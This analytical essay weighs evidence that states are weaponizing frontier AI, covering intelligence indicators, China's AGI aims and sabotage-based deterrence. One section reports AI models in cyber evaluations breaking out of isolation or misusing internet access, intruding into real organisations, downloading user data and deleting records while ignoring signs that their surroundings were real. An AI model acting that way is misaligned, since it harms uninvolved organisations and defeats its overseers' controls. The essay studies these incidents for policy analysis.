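Some military users need almost no integration. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked actor had used Claude to try to target US naval forces. A person with an account can make such an attempt without a new military command or a classified network. Anthropic could report the case because the actor was using its service. If the actor had downloaded an open-weight model and run it privately, the attempt might have gone unreported.

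### When an attack is really a test

In cyber operations, gaining access to a foreign network may itself be preparation for an attack, but testing and espionage can begin with the same intrusion. Hickey notes that a state might enter a network for defensive reasons and later use that access offensively.

An outsider could badly misread such an intrusion, as an incident in July 2026 showed. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company referred to an "attacker", did not know which model was responsible and had informed law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their cyber abilities internally, and they had broken out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's infrastructure to find the answers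 to the test.

Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found that six had led to break-ins at three real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, but developers now run so many tests that even rare accidents can affect real victims. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

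In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. The company could reasonably have taken the download for espionage and the deletion for sabotage.

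| Who was testing | How the models reached the internet | How the case came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of isolation | The victim detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later identified its models |
| Anthropic, four cases | Someone had left the connection open by mistake | Anthropic searched its old records |
| UK AI Security Institute | The testers had deliberately allowed access | The institute reported it |

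In the last case, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes separately, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. So an apparent attack can come from a faulty test setup, a model that breaks out of its isolation, or a model that misuses access its testers intentionally gave it.

Anthropic, which developed the models, found their behaviour hard to explain, and a foreign government with only its own network logs would know far less. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning a failure of the models to behave as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what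 Claude believed based on what Claude said.

### What the intruder does next

The length of the access and the choice of target are better evidence of intent than the break-in. A test should stop when the task ends or the tester notices a mistake. Spies usually want information, so they look for systems that hold secrets. An actor preparing an attack has more reason to keep access to systems that hold few secrets but would cause harm if they failed, such as the controls of a power station. These patterns overlap, since a spy may stay for years and a state may decide only later to use its access for sabotage.

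The test incidents also make it easier for a government caught attacking another country's network to claim that a model escaped from an experiment. An honest tester can support that explanation by giving its records to independent investigators, as Anthropic agreed to do with METR. A government that had planned the intrusion would risk much more by opening its records, so a refusal would be some evidence against its story. It would not be proof, because an honest military laboratory also has secrets to protect.

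### Strong evidence that arrives late

The signs that best distinguish real integration from show tend to appear last. Doctrine and announcements can come years before use, but they commit a military to little. Dependence usually becomes visible only after people have relied on a system for some time. The public learned of Grok's role after the strikes, and Project Maven was in use well before its official status reflected that.

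An example with invented figures shows what this does to an indicator. Suppose that outsiders see working integration before the first use in 15 per cent of real moves to weaponize a model, and seem to see it in 1 per cent of other cases. The likelihood ratio is 15, so a sighting would raise an estimate of 5 per cent to about 44 per cent. But if they see nothing, the ratio is:

probability of seeing nothing in a real move ÷ probability of seeing nothing otherwise = 0.85 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.86

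The estimate would fall only from 5 per cent to about 4.3 per cent. A government could therefore take a sighting very seriously and still be almost no more reassured when there isn't one.

Earlier signs of integration, such as a new training course, are weaker evidence but leave more time to respond. Discovering integration late still helps in judging whether the actor can repeat or expand what it has done.

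### Display units and staged demonstrations

A government that wants to look as if it has integrated AI can equip one unit, staff it with the best operators and invite an audience. It might fly drones that appear to coordinate themselves while hidden operators control them. Even a genuine demonstration shows only that the system worked once, in conditions the government chose.

Inspecting equipment may not show whether it uses frontier AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable physical test. Hickey adds that even an inspector with access to a weapon would struggle to confirm which AI model it normally used, because its owner can easily change the software.

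Observers should look for activity that a display doesn't require. If the system is entering service, ordinary units will need it as well as the showpiece unit, instructors will have to train replacement operators, and someone will have to supply spare parts and updates. Seeing a second and third unit of average soldiers use the system would be more convincing than a more spectacular show by the first.

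It is easier to hide integration than to fake it for long. A military can describe a targeting tool as an office assistant, or add a new model to software its staff already use. Neither requires a new building or unit, and the supplier may not know what the operators ask the model to do.

### Verdict on the five tests

| Test | Announcement, planned command or demonstration | Working integration |
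|---|---|---|
| Cost to a pretender | Low to moderate | High, because it uses up trained people and disrupts existing routines |
| Reversibility | Easy until the force creates posts and careers | Hard once units have given up their older methods |
| Innocent explanations | Publicity, experiment, rivalry between services | Office work, defence or logistics, unless the system is tied to targets or weapons |
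| Visibility to outsiders | Good, because the actor usually wants an audience | Poor before use, sometimes better afterwards |
| Faking and hiding | Easy to fake | Hard to fake at scale, but easy to hide, especially in cyber operations |

As a rough guess, a single demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1.5 for weaponization. Access to a classified network, like isolated computing capacity, might have a ratio of 2 to 5, since the work there could be translation or planning. If trained operators are using a model with live target data, under a commander with authority to act, the ratio might be 20 or more, and by then the actor would have nearly completed the move.

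A single AI-driven intrusion is weak evidence, with a ratio probably below 2, because developers' own tests have caused several such intrusions. Lasting access to the controls of several power or water systems would be far stronger evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 10 or more, if investigators could identify who was behind it.

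## Weighing the indicators together, with China as the example

The table below ranks the main candidate indicators that an actor is moving to weaponize a frontier model, from strongest to weakest. The order and the ratios are working judgements that no one has tested against real cases.

| Indicator | Cost to a pretender | Reversibility | Innocent explanations | Visibility to outsiders | Faking and hiding | Rough likelihood ratio |
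|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operators using a model on live targets, under a commander with authority to act | High | Hard | Few | Very poor | Hard to fake, easy to hide | 20 or more |
| Production order for an offensive system, with operators and upkeep | High | Fairly hard | Few | Fair in the United States, poor in China | Hard to fake for long, possible to hide | 10 or more |
| Lasting access to the controls of several power or water systems | High | Easy | Few | Poor | Hard to fake, easy to hide | 10 or more |
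| Isolated government computing, or a model on a classified network | Fairly high | Fairly hard | Several | Poor | Hard to fake at scale, easy to hide when small | 2 to 5 |
| One tender with offensive wording | Low | Easy | Several | Good where governments publish | Easy to fake and to hide | About 2 |
| Researchers on one topic vanish from public view | Moderate | Easy | Several | Fair, after some months | Possible to fake and to hide | About 2 |
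| Security raised from SL3 to SL4 | High | Mixed | Many | Poor | Easy to claim and to hide | About 1.5 |
| Demonstration or planned command | Low to moderate | Easy | Many | Good | Easy to fake | 1 to 1.5 |
| Commercial data centre | Low | Easy | Very many | Good if large | Hard to fake, easy to put to another use | Just above 1 |
| Withheld model, or travel approvals for staff | Usually low | Easy | Many | Fair | Easy to fake | About 1 |

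A ranking for the capability threshold would be different. For instance, a closed compound where AI researchers worked under false names would be near the top.

Outsiders rarely see the steps in the first three rows, so they usually have to rely on several weaker indicators, which are often not independent. If four indicators were independent and each had a ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 16, enough to raise an estimate of 5 per cent to about 46 per cent.

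### Indicators with a common cause

Suppose an analyst sees two steps, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 25 and an estimate of 5 per cent rises to about 57. If one policy caused both, the correct calculation is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first step × ratio of the second step among actors who have already taken the first

For example, a government that treats AI as a strategic industry may tighten security at its laboratories and move some of its computing onto isolated networks, whether or not it wants a weapon. Suppose that, among actors who have tightened security, 90 per cent of those making a real move also isolate their computers, and so do 80 per cent of the others. Isolating computers then has a ratio of only 1.125. The combined ratio is about 5.6, and the estimate rises to about 23 per cent, barely more than the 21 per cent from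 tightened security alone.

The analyst therefore has to ask how surprising the second step would be to someone who already knew about the first. The same question applies to reports. Most of those on China's travel approvals, for example, trace back to Bloomberg.

Two indicators can also be stronger evidence together than the product of their ratios. An owner may leave a finished data centre idle because demand is weak, or buy more chips because demand is strong, but doing both at once needs an unusual explanation.

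### What it means to see nothing

Seeing nothing is also evidence. In the earlier example, a step appears in 80 per cent of real moves and 4 per cent of other cases. Analysts would therefore see nothing in 20 per cent of real moves and 96 per cent of other cases:

ratio for seeing nothing = 0.20 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.2

That would lower an estimate of 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that analysts would notice the step if it happened.

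| Share of real movers' steps that stay hidden | Ratio for seeing nothing | An estimate of 5 per cent falls to |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 1.1 per cent |
| Half | 0.63 | 3.2 per cent |
| Nine in ten | 0.96 | 4.8 per cent |

Absences can have a common cause too. If half of the real movers hide each step, five independent absences give a combined ratio of about 0.1, which is strongly reassuring. But if a single secrecy order hides all five steps, the last four absences add almost nothing to the first.

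### Deception as a separate hypothesis

The calculations so far have compared a real move with everything else, which groups an actor doing nothing unusual with one that is posturing. Because the two behave very differently, it is better to give posturing its own starting estimate and predictions, as in this invented example.

| | Real move | Show | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 5% | 5% | 90% |
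| Chance of a televised demonstration | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Estimate after the demonstration | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| Chance that ordinary units then train on the system | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Estimate after seeing that training | 80% | 14% | 6% |

If the analyst had left out the possibility of a show and added its 5 per cent to "neither", the estimate of a real move after the demonstration would have been 34 per cent instead of 22. With a show included, the estimate would fall from 22 per cent to about 13 if the analyst looked for the training and did not find it, and a show would then be more than three times as likely as a real move.

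The opposite deception, in which an actor hides a real move behind ordinary activity, also needs its own column. It is harder to handle, because anyone who suspects it can treat every innocent sign as part of the disguise. American intelligence did something like this in the 1980s, when, according to Yarhi-Milo, its estimates presented Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's arms-control proposals as propaganda in a campaign of deception. Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty on medium-range missiles nor the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

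Weinberger could have been right that a deceiver would sign a treaty. But a deceiver should be less willing than a sincere reformer to give up a war it had fought for years, so the withdrawal should have made deception seem at least somewhat less likely. Analysts who suspect deception should write down in advance which actions a deceiver would be unlikely to take.

### The dispute over China's aims

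Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese state is rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Such a rush would be an attempt to reach that level of capability, and would not by itself show that China meant to weaponize the result.

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers mostly compete over efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products such as cars and robots. Shortages of advanced chips and money, along with government policy, push them in this direction. Chan notes exceptions, including the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, who talk about AGI. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) said more bluntly that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries.

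Others have reached similar conclusions. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who are intent on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Xi Jinping sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, and that it is still "far and away the technology they care the most about".

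Two of Chan's three races, efficiency and robotics, are nearly as consistent with a dash for AGI as with no dash. A state that wanted AGI but lacked chips would also value efficiency. Robotics could be part of a dash because, as CSET's *China's Embodied AI* explains, many in China believe that general intelligence can develop through interaction between a body, a brain and their environment. Adoption is better evidence against a dash, since chips that serve customers are not available for research, though revenue from those customers could fund research.

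The most telling fact in the Brookings essay is that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited purchases to favour China's own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have bought as many as it could, though a more patient one might have accepted a delay to avoid depending on an American supplier.

The argument that China is making a dash for AGI relies more on official documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project and traces it to a 2017 national plan that listed general AI models and theory among its research goals. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai later adopted AGI programmes. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through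 the economy, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Some of this evidence depends on reading AGI into texts that do not mention it. The Jamestown article acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, but says the speech presupposed the goal of building AGI. Translation is another problem. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which may or may not match human intelligence. In a provincial plan, the term may therefore refer to something like a good chatbot.

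The two sides also disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Jamestown Foundation article says the pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot", and that Beijing treats frontier research and adoption as goals that support each other. This is a weaker claim than saying Beijing is racing to build AGI, since it describes AGI as one goal among several.

The evidence about companies has changed faster than the evidence about the state. In September 2025, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay in The Wire China, contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. After the release of two strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, another Wire China article called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were not focused on the frontier. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder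 told investors of a devotion to building AGI.

Chinese scientists and executives now also talk openly about AI that improves itself. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reports that researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the developer Z.ai, calls self-improvement a critical path to AGI. These statements are good evidence of what the laboratories want but much weaker evidence of what the government has decided, because American companies have pursued AGI for years without a state-led dash.

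In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The warning suggests that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously. A government that does so might hurry towards AGI or try to restrain it, so the warning does little to distinguish between the hypotheses.

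### Putting numbers on the dispute

To compare the explanations, an analyst has to define them so that only one can be true.

- **Open dash.** The central government gives AGI priority over other uses of chips, money and engineers, and does not hide it.
- **Hidden dash.** The government has made the same decision but presents its policy as ordinary adoption.
- **Mainly civilian adoption.** There is no state-led dash, and the armed forces are mostly experimenting.
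- **Wide military adoption.** There is no state-led dash, but the armed forces are putting existing kinds of model to use in many roles.

Wide military adoption of AI needs separate treatment because observers can easily mistake it for a dash to AGI. An army can use today's models for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations without anyone trying to build AGI. Chan told Congress that China was not making such a dash, but that its military and security agencies had long sought AI for both defence and attack. There is some military interest in AGI too. Hannas and colleagues cite two Chinese military academics who in 2018 called for more research on using it in weapons. But a journal article takes little effort to produce and does not commit the army to anything.

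A fifth possibility is that China is bluffing by exaggerating its pursuit of AGI to impress rivals. The calculation omits this because Chinese officials talk mostly about adoption, which fits badly with a bluff.

The table gives illustrative ranges for how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis. These ranges are guesses, and a specialist on China might choose quite different ones.

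| Observation | Open dash | Hidden dash | Mainly civilian adoption | Wide military adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National plans refer to general AI but stress adoption | 20–40% | 50–70% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Beijing limits imports of H200 chips | 10–30% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Satellite searches find no site close to the largest American ones | 10–30% | 40–60% | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| Heads of leading laboratories talk openly about AGI | 70–90% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
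| The armed forces publish thousands of small requests for AI | 50–70% | 50–70% | 50–70% | 80–100% |

The third row is based on searches like the one that measured Huawei's Horinger campus. If Z.ai's reported 1-gigawatt site is real and full of chips, the row is wrong.

If the observations are independent, the analyst multiplies the midpoints in each column. For an open dash, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 is about 0.006. The products for the other columns are 0.027 for a hidden dash, 0.084 for mainly civilian adoption and 0.126 for wide military adoption. The analyst then multiplies each product by the starting estimate for its hypothesis.

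Suppose the analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance each for an open dash and a hidden one, and 40 per cent each for mainly civilian adoption and wide military adoption. After weighing the indicators, the chances are about 1 per cent for an open dash, 3 for a hidden one, 38 for mainly civilian adoption and 58 for wide military adoption. The gap between the two kinds of adoption comes entirely from the army's requests, most of which were small and may have been trials, so it deserves little confidence.

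The first three observations probably share a cause. A policy of favouring adoption and domestic chips would shape the national plans, limit imports and leave China with fewer chips for a giant site. The cautious approach is to keep the satellite searches and drop the other two.

| Starting estimate of a dash, open or hidden | Result if all five observations are independent | Result if the first three count as one |
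|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 4% | 9% |
| 50% | 13% | 29% |

The choice of likelihoods matters at least as much. With a starting estimate of 20 per cent and five independent observations, the values in each range most favourable to a dash give a probability of about 21 per cent, and the least favourable give about 0.5 per cent. At the midpoints of the ranges, the public evidence lowers the probability of a state-led dash whatever the starting estimate. It lowers the probability of a hidden dash much less, because most of the evidence is the absence of visible signs.

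### The observation that would change the estimate most

The most useful discovery would be that the Chinese government had taken large numbers of chips and engineers from profitable companies and put them into one central programme to train a general model, much as Soviet authorities took trucks from the harvest in 1968. The companies would lose income and customers, and the government would have no reason to impose that loss if it only wanted to spread AI through the economy.

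Suppose analysts would detect such a transfer in 60 per cent of open dashes and 30 per cent of hidden ones, and would wrongly think they had found one in 2 per cent of other cases. Finding one would raise the 4 per cent estimate to about 41 per cent and the 9 per cent estimate to about 68 per cent. Looking and finding none would lower the 4 per cent estimate only to about 2.5 per cent.

China's chip industry suggests what a Chinese push for AGI might look like. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to make the whole chip supply chain largely self-sufficient, and says the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. A comparable effort for AGI would probably need a coordinator, as Huawei is for chips, and it would involve enough companies that some would talk. The comparison is imperfect because AGI may require chips that China cannot yet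 make in sufficient numbers. A patient government might therefore start with the chips, and the early years of its push for AGI would look just like the present chip programme.

### A watchboard for Chinese AI

Hannas and colleagues proposed a standing "watchboard" that would search Chinese research databases, news and websites for signs of progress towards general AI and alert human analysts. They distinguish a watchboard, which implies progress towards a defined end, from ordinary monitoring, which they call "observation without expectation". They admit that general AI has no agreed definition or precedents, so their project falls between the two.

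The first of three lists contains about 30 general indicators. Several resemble the candidates ranked above, including the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, "black" AI programmes, larger premises, concentrations of computing resources and suspicious purchases by the police and security ministries. Others, such as algorithmic advances and bigger budgets, would appear in any country with an active AI industry. The second list covers research topics, and the third contains keywords in English and Chinese.

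Hannas and colleagues describe a success and a failure. They count Xiamen University as the success. Another researcher had dropped it from a survey of AGI projects after its programme ended. Searches in 2021 turned up a reinvigorated AI institute there, with many permanent posts and links to companies working on AGI. The searches did not find an active AGI programme, but Hannas and colleagues called this a "distinction without a difference". Indicators are much less useful if their users count a case as a success whether or not they find what they were looking for.

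Hannas and colleagues were slow to recognise Wuhan as a centre of general AI research. A school at Wuhan University had ranked first in China for AI papers in Chinese journals in 2015 and second in 2020. The national science foundation had also given a professor at another Wuhan university a brain-mapping grant of $10.2 million, almost 90 times the average for similar projects. Hannas and colleagues had seen the grant but excluded it from their totals as an outlier. A warning system should flag unusual figures like this.

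The keyword list shows how easily automatic searches can go wrong. It translates "intelligence explosion" as a phrase meaning "knowledge explosion", so a search for that phrase would have missed the term that *Qiushi* used in 2026, though other keywords might have caught the article. The list also includes "relative strength index", a tool for share traders, presumably because it and recursive self-improvement share the initials RSI.

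The proposal calls for a small staff of about 11, most of them linguists, analysts or data specialists. Its main gap is that it does not estimate how often any of the indicators appears when nothing unusual is happening. The staff could start by running the same searches on universities in countries that nobody suspects of a secret AGI programme. If a third of those universities looked as suspicious as Xiamen, the signs found at Xiamen would be very weak evidence of such a programme.

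### Leaders and intelligence agencies look at different things

Even a good set of indicators may not change a government's mind. In Yarhi-Milo's three cases, leaders and intelligence agencies drew on different evidence about the same adversary, and leaders disagreed among themselves about what a costly action meant.

Officials in the Carter administration disagreed about Soviet interventions abroad. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, concluded from Soviet involvement in Africa that Moscow had expansionist plans. In February 1978 he gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and did not mention Soviet military strength. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were merely taking opportunities, and continued to think so after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion transformed Carter's view, partly because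 he believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, when they met six months earlier. The intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions by Soviet military power.

Ronald Reagan's view changed in the opposite direction. Soviet actions that required sacrifice, especially the withdrawal from Afghanistan, impressed Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz. But Reagan also relied heavily on his personal impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He and Shultz had fundamentally revised their opinion of Soviet aims by mid-1988, and the intelligence agencies did so only in mid-1989.

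Words are easy to produce, but in 1930s Britain, German speeches and writings were a better guide to Hitler's intentions than meeting him or counting his forces. Neville Chamberlain came away from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression that "here was a man who could be relied upon". The military chiefs, who counted German forces, had estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after the war actually began. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, relied largely on German speeches, broadcasts and Hitler's own writings, and had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe.

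Yarhi-Milo also found a circular argument in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of the same intentions. This is an extreme form of dependence, because the force estimates partly repeat the assumptions about intentions. An AI analyst would make the same mistake by assuming that China is dashing for AGI, using that assumption to estimate a large number of hidden chips, and then citing the estimate as proof of the dash.

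The same split could easily appear over Chinese AI. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed to "some joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of the meeting was short and gave little more detail, according to jacquesthibs. A president may weigh such a conversation heavily, while intelligence agencies keep counting chips. Mistakes by either would be easier to correct if both wrote down, before the next summit or satellite survey, how likely each result would be under each hypothesis.

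## Whether such indicators can support deterrence or agreements

A wrong estimate of a rival's AI programme does limited harm in an analyst's report, but it is much more dangerous if a government is prepared to attack because of it.

### A threat to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

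The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might be able to dominate every other state, and one that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project either way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. They think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large data centres are hard to defend.

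Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before the harm, so it has to recognise a bid for dominance while there is still time to disrupt it. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". This is a deployment threshold, since the models would be doing real work inside the developer, but the danger is the capability that might follow. The threshold has little to do with weaponization, so an observer could see grounds for sabotage without finding any sign of an AI weapon.

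Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states would have to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. They suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and compare the resulting openness to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

### What a watching state could get wrong

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud-computing service. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. Arnold also imagines the opposite error, in which American agencies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches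 superintelligence first.

Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models, surprised senior officials in two US administrations in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies or inspectors to follow, and it may be spread across many laboratories. Finally, the spying that MAIM requires could cause a crisis, especially because the same operation could steal a rival's methods. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to understate its progress.

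Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". They warn that two sides might go to war because each thought it had a good chance of winning.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies how to halt the development of superintelligence, objects mainly to the red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, that it has the will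 to act, that the threat outweighs what the rival hopes to gain, and that the rival responds to incentives.

Abecassis argues that a red line at fully automated research comes about as late as possible, leaving little time between acceptable use and a decisive advantage. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI has risen rapidly, which shows how this might look. The company already runs more than the "thousands of AIs" in Hendrycks's example, and it remains on the permitted side only because the red line applies to "fully automated" research.

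Using threats to obtain inspections is also circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but needs a believable threat about that line to get them. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

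MIRI proposes earlier red lines, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. These would be much easier to monitor, but they would also cover much harmless activity. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided about red lines for a similar reason. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

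### How much the reply answers

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the whole danger. But it does not make the misreadings less likely, and under a policy of sabotaging rivals on suspicion, each misreading can lead more directly to an attack. An assessment of the policy therefore has to include them.

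Their answer on vague red lines is stronger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Deterrence can therefore work without a precise threshold. But the example doesn't show that deterrence can work when rivals can't tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a laboratory that handed the last of its research to AI might look the same from outside as it had the week before.

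Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If they are right, Abecassis's objection about lateness is much weaker. But rivals can only start to respond once observers recognise the recursion, and a developer could be well into it by then.

Proponents of MAIM argue that sabotage is useful even if it only causes delay. MAIM is meant to hold for some years until states can build something more stable, and repeated interference would show a rival how seriously others took the matter. They compare such sabotage with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison supports a modest version of the claim at best. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts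 to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate the programme away have not succeeded so far. China would be far more dangerous to attack.

The reply addresses the circularity least. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to begin with each state's own spying and sabotage and later develop into verification. That order is plausible, but in the first stage states would base their threats on the very evidence that Arnold distrusts.

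### When attacking becomes worthwhile

A simple calculation shows how sure a government would need to be. Suppose that sabotage has the same cost whether or not the rival is really making a bid for dominance, through retaliation, broken agreements and damage to ordinary services. Sabotage is then worthwhile on average if the estimated probability of a real bid is above:

threshold = cost of sabotage ÷ (cost of a missed bid × chance that the sabotage works)

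The inputs in the next table are all invented, including the loss of 1,000 units for a missed bid. The last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise a starting estimate of 5 per cent to the threshold.

| Response | Cost | Chance it stops a real bid | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20 | 20% | 10% | About 2 |
| Open cyberattack | 100 | 40% | 25% | About 6 |
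| Air strike | 300 | 60% | 50% | 19 |

On these figures, one ambiguous indicator could justify covert sabotage. An air strike would need stronger evidence. Seeing trained operators use a model on live targets would be about that strong as evidence of weaponization, but outsiders rarely see anything so clear.

The result depends most on how much harm leaders expect from a missed bid. If they put it at 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the thresholds fall to 1, 2.5 and 5 per cent. A government that initially put the probability of a bid at 5 per cent would then favour covert sabotage and a cyberattack before seeing any new evidence, and would be at the break-even point for an air strike. MAIM rests on the belief that a rival's success would threaten national survival, and the more firmly leaders hold that belief, the less any indicator can restrain them.

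Each side can also make this calculation from the other's position. Arnold describes the spiral that might follow, in which a state attacks first because it expects to be attacked.

The formula treats the decision as now or never, which makes attacking look better than it usually is. If a recursion takes months, a government can wait a few weeks for better evidence and lose little, but if it takes days, waiting could be fatal. The disagreement about speed therefore affects how much evidence a government can safely demand before acting, as well as whether sabotage would arrive in time.

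The risk from false alarms also grows over time. If two governments each had a 2 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be about 33 per cent. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that leaders could have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack by the other government.

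A channel for asking questions would be an easy way to lower that risk. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the dialogue on superintelligence and the incident-reporting channel that the United States announced after Xi Jinping's visit in September. Neither includes enforcement or verification. A government whose model had escaped from a test could use the channel to say so, but a government could also use it to lie. The channel gives governments time to check a story, but they still need evidence to check it.

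### Signals of restraint

A state can try to supply that evidence on purpose. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. It proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require trust.

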